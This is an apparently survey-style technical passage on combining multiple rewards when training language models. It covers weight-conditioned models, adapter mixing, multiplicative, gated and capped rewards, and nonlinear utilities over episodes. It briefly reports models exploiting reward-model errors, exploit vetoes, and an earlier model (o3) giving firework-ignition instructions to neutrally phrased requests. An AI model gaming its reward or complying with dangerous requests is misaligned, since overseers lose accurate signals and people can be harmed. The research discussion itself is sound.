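If two models predict values of 0 and 1 for a pixel, with variances of 1 and 0.25, equal weights give a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4. The mean is closer to the second prediction because that prediction is more certain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their combination is exact for an objective they define separately for each step. This objective is how much the step improves on what the pretrained model would be expected to achieve, minus a KL penalty for that step. They don't claim to find the best distribution over finished images, so their proof avoids the difficulty with token-by-token rescaling. In tests with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the method did better than earlier ways of combining models during generation.

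### Putting the weights in the prompt

A developer can train one model to respond to different weights instead of training a separate model for each reward. *Conditional language policy*, a method from 2024, trains one model on many weighted rewards and supplies the current weights through the prompt or adjustable parameters.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train a model on an existing set of responses, without reinforcement learning. They score each response with every reward model and add the scores to the response's prompt. They then train the model to reproduce the response from the prompt and scores. Bad responses are useful too, because they teach the model what low-scoring responses look like.

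Few existing responses score high on several rewards, so Yang and colleagues add a second stage. They ask the model for responses with the highest score on every reward but one and a random score on that one. They then score these responses, discard those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and train on the rest together with some of the original data.

The last step converts a user's weights into requested scores. With $d$ objectives, the requested score is the maximum for any objective with a weight of at least $1/d$, and proportionally lower within the score range for smaller weights. For two objectives with scores from −2 to 2, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become requests for 2 and 0.4. Equal weights become requests for the maximum on both, which may be impossible to achieve.

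The method took about 10% of the computing time of separate reinforcement learning runs for different weights, and it reached a better front in tests by Yang and colleagues. Later comparisons were mixed. Xie and colleagues measured hypervolumes of 0.45 and 0.66 for the method on their two assistant tasks, far below those for averaging parameters. On summaries, the method had the highest hypervolume of any method, 1.23, but only six of the settings they tested produced non-dominated results.

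### Training one model on many weights

Multi-Objective Control, or MOC, also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with reinforcement learning. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. During training, the program draws one of eleven weight vectors, adds it to the prompt, samples a response and scores it. The model then learns to increase

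$$c_1\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}-c_2\max\big(0,\;\text{MSE}(E[\mathbf{r}],\mathbf{w})-\phi\big).$$

$\mathbf{J}$ contains the usual training objective for each reward. MSE is the average squared difference between the expected rewards and the weights, and $\phi$ is the difference allowed without a penalty. The program recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training so that an update tends to improve both terms.

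The second term, a squared difference between the weights and the average rewards, can improve while the weighted reward falls. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the model earns average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The term would improve if the rewards fell to 0.7 and 0.3, even though the model would then do worse on both objectives. The term also depends on the zero point and scale of each reward model. He and colleagues accept this kind of compromise, arguing that a controllable model should match a user's request and not simply maximize rewards.

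Matching a requested trade-off helps where the front is flat. In a small test problem, an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood. Nine policies trained with ordinary weighted sums mostly concentrated on one activity or the other, the same jump between corner policies as in the earlier two-state example. A single MOC policy produced compromises close to the requested proportions.

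On language tasks with Llama models, He and colleagues compared MOC with three other methods by hypervolume.

| Method | Humor and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate training with fixed weights | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Averaging parameters | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The separate training runs covered only five weight vectors, while the other methods covered eleven, so the separate runs had fewer chances to fill in the front. MOC also ordered its results correctly for all the weights tested and continued to work for weights it had not seen in training. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

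A model can also learn to ignore the weights and behave in much the same way for everyone. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, address this in their method for robots and other control problems, D³PO. They compare the model's behaviour under two nearby weight vectors, $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$, and add the penalty

$$\big(\text{KL}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbf{w}'})-\alpha\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\|_1\big)^2.$$

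The penalty is smallest when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights. This discourages the model from ignoring the weights. But the best policy may be the same across a range of weights, as it often is without a KL penalty, and in that case the extra variety in behaviour reduces the reward.

D³PO also applies PPO's limit on updates to each objective before adding the objectives together. Ambadkar and colleagues report that adding them first cancels 60–65% of the total size of the advantages. Much of this cancellation is intended, since a weighted sum lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Apart from normalization, weighting before or after the limit gives the same update unless the limit takes effect, so the benefit must come from how the limit and the normalization treat conflicting objectives. On problems with up to nine objectives, a single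 D³PO model found better fronts than the earlier methods, including collections of separate policies.

### Adapters trained together

The most recent of these methods combines parameter interpolation with training on many weights. In Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, the method is called LambdaMix. It keeps the original model fixed and gives each objective its own adapter. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, each affected matrix in the network becomes

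$$W(\mathbf{w})=W_0+\frac{a}{r}\sum_i w_i B_i A_i,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $B_iA_i$ is the adapter for objective $i$, $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $a$ is a scaling constant.

For each group of responses, the program chooses weights, uses them to mix the adapters, and generates the responses from the mixed model. It then standardizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, combines the rewards with the same weights, and updates the adapters. Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones. Unlike the models in a rewarded soup, the adapters learn from responses that they produced together.

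Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with other methods on four recent open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives results for helpfulness and harmlessness with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores across eleven weight settings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
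| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| LambdaMix trained only on equal weights | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Putting the weights in the prompt had little effect on behaviour here, and the other single-model methods, including an adaptation of MOC, had even smaller ranges. The last row helps explain LambdaMix's advantage. Almost half of its lead in hypervolume over prompting remains when training never varies the weights, so that part must come from other differences, such as its second adapter. LambdaMix's much wider range does come from varying the weights, and it disappears if training varies only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights.

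LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every parameter-averaging method and every single-model method on both tasks that used all four models, but a method that chooses between separately trained adapters beat it on the Olmo 3 model. In a mathematics task with formatting instructions, raising the accuracy weight from 0 to 1 on the largest model increased average accuracy from 47% to 95% and reduced the average share of instructions followed from 98% to 75%, with accuracy rising and instruction-following falling at every step.

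The weights affected individual responses less predictably than they affected the average. For one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score was 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness. All of these tests had only two objectives.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for $d$ objectives, with separate training for each weight vector as a baseline.

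| Method | Training runs | Memory in use | Computation per token | Match to the requested trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One per weight vector | One model per weight vector | One model | Direct, if training succeeds |
| Averaging parameters | $d$ | One model per mixture in use | One model | Usually in the right order, but can miss the best compromise |
| Combining predictions | $d$ | $d$ models or adapters | $d$ models | Exact for whole responses in theory, approximate in practice |
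| Weights in the prompt | 1 | One model | One model | Varies widely, and the model may hardly respond |
| Adapters trained together | 1 | One model and $d$ adapters | One model | Wide range in tests with two objectives |

Karouzos and Aletras also counted the responses generated during training for two objectives. LambdaMix and prompting each needed 32,000, averaging needed 64,000, and five separate models needed 160,000. A single run can save a lot of training, but it requires all the objectives at the start. With averaging or combined predictions, a developer who later adds a reward for brevity can train one more model and keep the others.

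The best method also depends on the number of users. When the weights are in the prompt, one model can process requests with different weights together. Averaging parameters suits a user or company that keeps the same weights for a long time, since the program can merge the parameters once and discard the originals. If every request has different weights, the program has to keep merging parameters or store many merged copies. Combining predictions avoids merging but multiplies the computation for every response, so it is most useful for trying out weights before committing to one model.

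Any of these methods lets a provider give users control of the weights, and users may choose weights that the provider never would. Karouzos and Aletras warn that lowering the weight on harmlessness may produce more harmful responses, and they recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed. The formula for combining predictions also accepts negative weights. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights on a helpful and a safe model from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, because the negative weight steered the output away from what the safe model had learned. A provider can review every model in a small portfolio, but it can test only a sample of the settings when weights are continuous, so it has to limit users to a range where it has good reason to trust the results.

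## Multiplying, gating and capping the rewards of a single response

With a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can always make up for a low score on another, and changing the weights only changes how high the first score has to be.

A developer who finds this unacceptable can combine the scores of a single response with some other function $f$ and keep the usual training algorithm. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps its earlier form, with $f$ in place of the weighted sum:

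$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{f(r_1,\dots,r_d)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Tasks with rewards at many steps need a different treatment.

### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a formula from a definition of a good response. A response is good on an objective if a person would prefer it, on that objective, to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference could be "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it could be one of the better answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good on objective $i$ is

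$$p_i=\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose the developer wants to start from the reference model and make each response more likely the better its chance of being good on every objective:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good on all objectives})^{1/\beta}.$$

Comparing this with the formula for the best policy shows that the reward must be $\log P(\text{good on all objectives})$. To calculate it from separate reward models, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each objective is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

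$$f=\sum_i\log\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

The rule therefore subtracts a reference score from each reward, takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, and adds the results. The subtraction also removes each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

In their example, one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores, measured from the references, are (2.20, 2.20) and (−0.20, 4.60). Both add up to 4.39, so a plain sum rates the responses equally. The log-sigmoid rule in effect multiplies the chances, which gives $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for the first response and $0.45\times0.99=0.4455$ for the second. If the reference model produces the two responses equally often, the rule makes the first about 1.8 times as likely as the second with $\beta=1$, and about 395 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$.

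The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so a small improvement on objective $i$ counts in proportion to $1-p_i$, the chance that the response falls short on that objective. For the second response, these effective weights are 0.55 and 0.01. Raising a score that is already high adds almost nothing. If a response is level with the reference on an objective, improving it on that objective adds at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. If both scores are far below their references, however, the effective weights are both close to 1, and the rule behaves like a plain sum again.

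The same flattening also helps when there is only one reward. If one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance, training on the raw scores makes the second about ten times as likely as the first, although a person might hardly notice the difference. Training on the transformed reward makes the second only 1.01 times as likely.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tried nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and compared the best of them with the log-sigmoid rule. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The log-sigmoid rule did better at every distance from the starting model, and also when the researchers selected the best of up to 191 samples instead of training the model. The weighted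 sum's results got worse when training moved the model far from its starting point, which suggests that the model was exploiting errors in the reward models. This measure of success favours the log-sigmoid rule, which is designed to make responses good on both objectives, but it is the right measure for a developer with that goal.

The researchers also tested the two parts of the rule separately, using only the helpfulness reward. Subtracting the reference made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all the scores for a prompt equally. Taking the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using the raw reward.

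### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI multiplied rewards together in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on the apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full instructions when a user asked in neutral, technical terms how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

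Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives a safety score $s$ between 0, for a severe or definite violation of the safety policy, and 1, for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

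$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Suppose a dangerous full answer scores $h=1$ for helpfulness and $s=0$ for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and safe general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the guidance gets the highest reward. A weighted sum with 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety would give 0.80, 0.28 and 0.68, so the dangerous answer would get the highest reward.

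Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader found the two models equally safe but scored the safe-completion model about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. However, the grader found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

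These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying rewards is better than adding them, because no model in the comparison added the same two scores. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour and changed the example answers so that the model learned to give partial help as well as to comply or refuse. The new helpfulness score gave credit for constructive refusals.

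### Changing only the combination

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of how scores are combined. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, using a checklist of criteria for each question, and varied how the scores were combined while keeping the criteria the same. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right.

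| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

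With the weighted sum, the model learned to add easy advice and neglect or bury the important part. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making the answers shorter or changing the weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

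Grouping criteria under an all-or-nothing rule can reward progress on a difficult criterion more than equal progress on an easy one. Consider a group of three equally weighted criteria, in which the model gives a needed emergency referral 10% of the time and each of two simple reminders 50% of the time. If the criteria are independent, the chance of satisfying all three is 0.025. Always giving the first reminder would add 0.167 to the average score under a sum, but only 0.025 under the all-or-nothing rule. Raising the referral rate by the same 50 percentage points, to 60%, would also add 0.167 under a sum, but would add 0.125 under the all-or-nothing rule, five times as much as the reminder.

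A version that gave partial credit for each rewritten group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, and the single overall judgement did about as well, so a strict all-or-nothing rule was not essential. These alternatives avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding the results, but they don't fully solve the problem. The groups' scores still go into a sum, and all the trained models in the table were less appropriate than the untrained one. The problem also depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum improved appropriateness for writing.

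Multiplication has also helped with length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the task reward $R$ by

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the chosen value of 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. When the researchers added a length term to the reward instead, the model quickly became brief and its task reward fell, whatever coefficient they used. The product avoided this collapse.

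To see why, subtract the group's average from the product:

$$RS-E[RS]=R(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S(R-\mu_R)-\text{Cov}(R,S),$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group averages. The first term multiplies the difference in length by the task reward, so brevity counts for little in a bad response and for nothing if the reward is zero. In a sum, it counts equally in every response. If $R$ can only be 0 or 1, the product gives credit for brevity only to correct answers, like the conditional length reward in the GDPO experiments.

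On AIME 2024 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the product scored 60.1% with an average of 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO. The GRPO baseline had no length penalty, so the comparison shows that the method works but not how much better it is than a well-designed sum.

Multiplication requires nonnegative scores. Suppose a reward model scores two bad responses at −2, and the longer one is multiplied by 0.6 and the shorter one by 0.75. Their rewards are then −1.2 and −1.5, so the longer response gets the higher reward. Li and colleagues avoided this in their chat experiments by subtracting the score of a reference response and applying a sigmoid, which puts every reward between 0 and 1.

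### Gates and vetoes

A gate ignores some scores unless a condition holds. An early example comes from Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), which used separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The developers then converted the scores to an unbounded scale and standardized them, which made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

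On Meta's safety test, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe and it missed 45% of the unsafe responses. If the prompt had no safety tag, a missed response was scored only on helpfulness.

Near the threshold, the rule can also give a lower reward to a safer and equally helpful response. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05. If its safety score is 0.14, its reward is 0.14, but if the safety score rises to 0.16, the reward drops to 0.05. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this problem, because raising one of two non-negative numbers never lowers their product.

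More recent gates usually keep a weighted sum but cancel it when a response lacks something essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the whole reward becomes zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Additional criteria can then distinguish between acceptable responses but cannot raise the reward of an unacceptable one. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the checklist score by the results of pass-or-fail tests for known ways of exploiting the reward. For software agents, *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) withholds the reward for choosing a tool if a program cannot parse the agent's action.

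A one-sided veto is useful when the reward can be negative. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts with a preference score $z$ for each image and computes

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if a check detects a known exploit and 0 otherwise. An image that exploits the scorer and gets 1.5 ends up with 0, while one that gets −0.8 keeps its −0.8. Multiplying by zero would have raised the second score. The veto also gives no bonus for avoiding the exploit, so the model cannot collect extra reward by satisfying the check on an otherwise poor image.

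### Capping and diminishing returns

A developer can also limit how much very high scores contribute without setting the whole reward to zero. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the economic idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. In the version that worked best for them, a reward $r$ with an acceptable level $\tau$ becomes

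$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\log(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\ b(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

They set $\tau=0$ and $b=2$, transformed only the harmlessness reward, and added the raw helpfulness reward. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while response B scores 7 and −3. The plain sums are 3 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks higher. After the transformation, the totals are 2.69 and 1, so A ranks higher. If B's helpfulness were 9 instead of 7, its transformed total would be 3 and it would rank higher again. Enough helpfulness can therefore still offset harm, though the transformation changes how much is needed.

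The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a larger Gemma model as the judge. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the transformed version to the plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons.

The steeper penalty accounted for most of the benefit. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept it but made the reward linear above the threshold, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. When they kept the logarithm but set $b=1$, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model avoided answering many questions. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these settings. A threshold of zero is also hard to justify for a Bradley-Terry reward, since its zero point is arbitrary.

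A stricter approach is maximin, which judges each response by its lowest score and so chooses the one whose worst score is highest. A soft maximin rule also gives some credit for the other scores. For example, a program can transform every score with

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}\log(1+x) & \text{if } x>0,\\ 1-e^{-x} & \text{if } x\le0,\end{cases}$$

and add the results. Response A then gets $\log3+\log2=1.79$. B's harmlessness score of −3 contributes −19.1, so B would need a helpfulness score of more than a billion to overtake A. This makes offsets practically impossible, but it also magnifies mistakes by the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores B's harmlessness at −4, its contribution drops from −19.1 to −53.6.

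Capping each score at both ends limits how far one very confident judgement can outweigh several others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study checklists in which a language-model judge scores each criterion by its log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Suppose one response has scores of 40, −5 and −5, and another has three scores of 9. The sums are 30 and 27, so the first response wins even though it fails two criteria. Limiting each score to between −10 and 10 changes the totals to 0 and 27.

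Fan and colleagues set these limits from the typical low and high scores in each group of responses. Their method ranked responses more accurately than the alternatives they tested, and it also worked best for training a writing model. A plain sigmoid was less useful because the judge's scores were often so far from zero that it mapped them very close to 0 or 1. With one judge, the raw scores ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly, compared with 74.6% for the sigmoid and 31.4% for yes-or-no scores, which left many responses tied. Removing the differences in scale between criteria also reduced accuracy, to 70.3%, even though the researchers used the correct labels to do it.

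### How the rules rank the same responses

The next table shows the two responses from the log-sigmoid example and a third, mediocre one. The middle columns give the probability that each response is good on each objective. The plain sum uses the raw scores, measured relative to the references, while the product and minimum use the probabilities.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Plain sum | Product | Minimum | Log-sigmoid |
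|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | −0.21 |
| Very helpful, less safe | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.81 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −1.02 |

When they use the same probabilities, the product and the log-sigmoid rule rank responses the same way, because the log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of the product. But the gaps between rewards differ. If two very unsafe responses have a 1% and a 0.1% chance of being good on both objectives, their products differ by only 0.009, while their log-sigmoid rewards differ by 2.3. With the same KL penalty, the log-sigmoid rule therefore pushes the model much harder to improve its worst responses.

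The minimum ranks the mediocre response above the less safe one, while the product does the reverse. Which is right depends partly on whether the judgements are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that a response is good on both objectives can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2).$$

The minimum is correct if the judgements overlap as much as possible, and the product is correct if they are independent. The range is 0.44 to 0.45 for the less safe response and 0.20 to 0.60 for the mediocre one, so either of these two could rank above the other. The balanced response has a range of 0.80 to 0.90 and comes first in every case, so the main conclusion of Wang and colleagues' example doesn't depend on the judgements being independent.

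The independence assumption is badly wrong when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. If two safety scorers each give a response a 50% chance of being safe and always agree, the chance of satisfying both is 50%, but the product is 25%. Multiplying rewards therefore counts duplicate objectives twice, as adding them does.

The reference scores also affect which response wins. Suppose a developer replaces the helpfulness reference with an answer that scores 3 points higher. The balanced response's chance of being good on helpfulness falls from 0.90 to 0.31, and the less safe response's falls from 0.99 to 0.83. The products are now 0.28 and 0.37, so the less safe response wins. A plain sum would still rate the two equally, because both lose 3 points. A developer who uses the log-sigmoid rule no longer has to set weights, but does have to choose references, and that choice can shift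 the balance just as much.

Rules that prevent one reward from offsetting another can also leave the training algorithm with little to learn from. If every response in a GRPO group has a safety score of zero, every multiplied reward is zero and so is every advantage, even if some responses are much closer to safe than others. The same happens when a response must meet every criterion on a long list. With ten independent criteria that each hold 70% of the time, fewer than 3% of responses satisfy all ten, and about 80% of groups of eight contain no such response. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, putting all the medical criteria into one criterion group gave identical rewards in about two thirds of the sampled response groups.

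*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) measured a similar effect in models that learn to produce candidates in proportion to their reward. In one test, which included a minimum requirement and an objective to suppress, taking the hard minimum gave the same tiny reward to 89.6% of all possible candidates, compared with 38.7% for the geometric mean (a root of the product).

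Using gates only for the objectives that need them can keep more of the signal. *FACES* (2026), which trains a model to give emotional support, averages three scores for how well the model understands the user. The total reward cannot exceed the lowest of this average, the score for the chosen strategy and the score for the final response. A better understanding of the situation can therefore offset a weak score for reading a facial expression, but it cannot make up for a harmful reply. Before applying this rule, the developers train the model on the sum of its format and response-quality scores, so that it produces some acceptable responses by the time the gates take effect.

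## Nonlinear utilities over many-step tasks

The nonlinear rules above apply to a response that receives its whole reward vector at once. An agent that acts many times collects reward vectors throughout an episode, and its results vary between episodes. A designer with a nonlinear utility function must therefore decide whether to apply it to the average outcome over many episodes or to the outcome of each one.

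### The average or each outcome

Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of total rewards in one episode and $f$ the utility function. The two criteria are

$$\text{SER}=f\big(E[\mathbf{G}]\big),\qquad \text{ESR}=E\big[f(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

The scalarized expected return (SER) is the utility function $f$ applied to the average returns over episodes. The expected scalarized return (ESR) is the average of $f$ applied to each episode's returns. The two are always equal if $f$ is a weighted sum.

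The earlier example had policies worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the utility is the smaller entry, an agent that tosses a coin in each episode to choose between the two extremes has an SER of 5, because its average return is (5, 5). Its ESR is 0, because every episode ends with (10, 0) or (0, 10). The policy that always gets (4, 4) scores 4 under both criteria, so it is worse than the coin toss under SER but better under ESR.

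SER suits repeated use, where good episodes can make up for bad ones, as in a bus network whose operator looks at yearly totals. ESR suits a person who gets a single outcome. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives the example of a patient whose treatment trades the chance of a cure against side effects. The patient is treated once, so an average over other patients doesn't help. The rules for single responses in the previous section also follow ESR, since they score each response before training averages the scores.

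Many situations lie in between. Suppose a user's utility is the smaller entry of their own average return over $n$ episodes, and the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme policies. The expected utility is 0 for one episode, 3.77 for ten and 4.60 for a hundred. It first exceeds the (4, 4) policy's constant utility of 4 at 16 episodes. An agent that alternates between the extremes does better, with a utility of 5 after any even number of episodes.

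According to Vamplew and colleagues, much of the research on multiple objectives has implicitly aimed at SER. In most standard test problems, the environment responds deterministically, so a deterministic policy gets the same result every time and the two criteria agree.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

A small game shows what goes wrong when rewards arrive over time. The agent first receives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, then chooses one of the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller entry of the summed rewards, and the criterion is ESR.

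Suppose the agent's state doesn't show what it has already received, so it has to choose the same way in both cases. If it takes (1, 0), its total is (2, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half, so the expected minimum is 0.5. Taking (0, 1) or tossing a coin also gives 0.5. An agent that remembers the first reward can take the other one and finish with (1, 1) every time, for a utility of 1.

The Bellman equation requires that the value of what happens next not depend on earlier rewards. A weighted sum meets this requirement because the reward $\mathbf{c}$ received so far adds the same constant, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$, to every option. But with the minimum, the value of a reward depends on what came before it. After (1, 0), taking (1, 0) again adds nothing to the utility and taking (0, 1) adds 1, while after (0, 1) these amounts are swapped. The value of taking (1, 0) in this state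 therefore can't be a single number.

The usual remedy is to make the accrued reward $\mathbf{c}$ part of the state. The agent then receives an ordinary reward of zero at every step and $f(\mathbf{c})$ at the end. Without discounting, the equation becomes

$$V(s,\mathbf{c})=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V\big(s',\,\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{R}(s,a,s')\big),\qquad V(\text{end},\mathbf{c})=f(\mathbf{c}).$$

This is a Bellman equation with one scalar reward, so any standard algorithm can in principle find the policy with the highest ESR.

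The number of states is a much larger problem. If each objective gives a reward of 0 or 1 on each of 100 steps, its total can take 101 values. With two objectives, the program may need up to 10,201 copies of every original state, and with four, more than 100 million. If rewards can be any real number, the program has to round them or rely on a neural network to generalize between similar totals. Learning also becomes harder because the agent gets no feedback until the episode is over.

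Many algorithms estimate a vector $\mathbf{Q}$ of expected future rewards for each action and choose the action with the highest $f(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{c}))$. This is correct if nothing random happens later in the episode, but otherwise it can select an action with lower expected utility. For example, at the start of an episode, an action that leads to either (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability has $\mathbf{Q}=(5,5)$. These algorithms choose it over an action that always leads to (4, 4), even though both of its possible outcomes have a utility of 0.

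### Chebyshev scalarization

Under SER, Chebyshev scalarization gives the designer a way to aim at a particular compromise. Let $V_i^*$ be the highest value that any policy can reach on objective $i$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the weight on that objective. The best policy is the one that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall,

$$\max_i\;\lambda_i\,(V_i^*-V_i^\pi).$$

In the example, the best value on each objective is 10. With equal weights of 0.5, the policy worth (4, 4) is selected because its score of 3 is lower than each extreme's score of 5. Among the three deterministic policies, it is selected whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, although no weighted sum selects it. If the agent may also choose at random between the extremes, a first weight of $w$ selects the mixture worth $(10w,\,10(1-w))$. A weight of 0.7 gives (7, 3) and 0.6 gives (6, 4), whereas a weighted sum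 would give (10, 0) for both.

Qiu and colleagues proved that every Pareto-optimal policy minimizes this score for some positive weights, whether or not policies may be stochastic. But some minimizers are only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy beats them on every objective at once. One of them might still be worse than another policy on one objective without being better on any. A smooth version avoids this by replacing the maximum with

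$$\mu\log\sum_i\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda_i(V_i^*-V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\Big),$$

where every shortfall counts a little and a smaller $\mu$ gives a closer match to the maximum.

The maximum has corners, which make it awkward to optimize directly. Qiu and colleagues use the fact that the largest number in a list equals the highest weighted average of the list. Leaving out a small constant, the problem becomes

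$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\mathbf{u}}\;\sum_i u_i\lambda_i\,(V_i^*-V_i^\pi),$$

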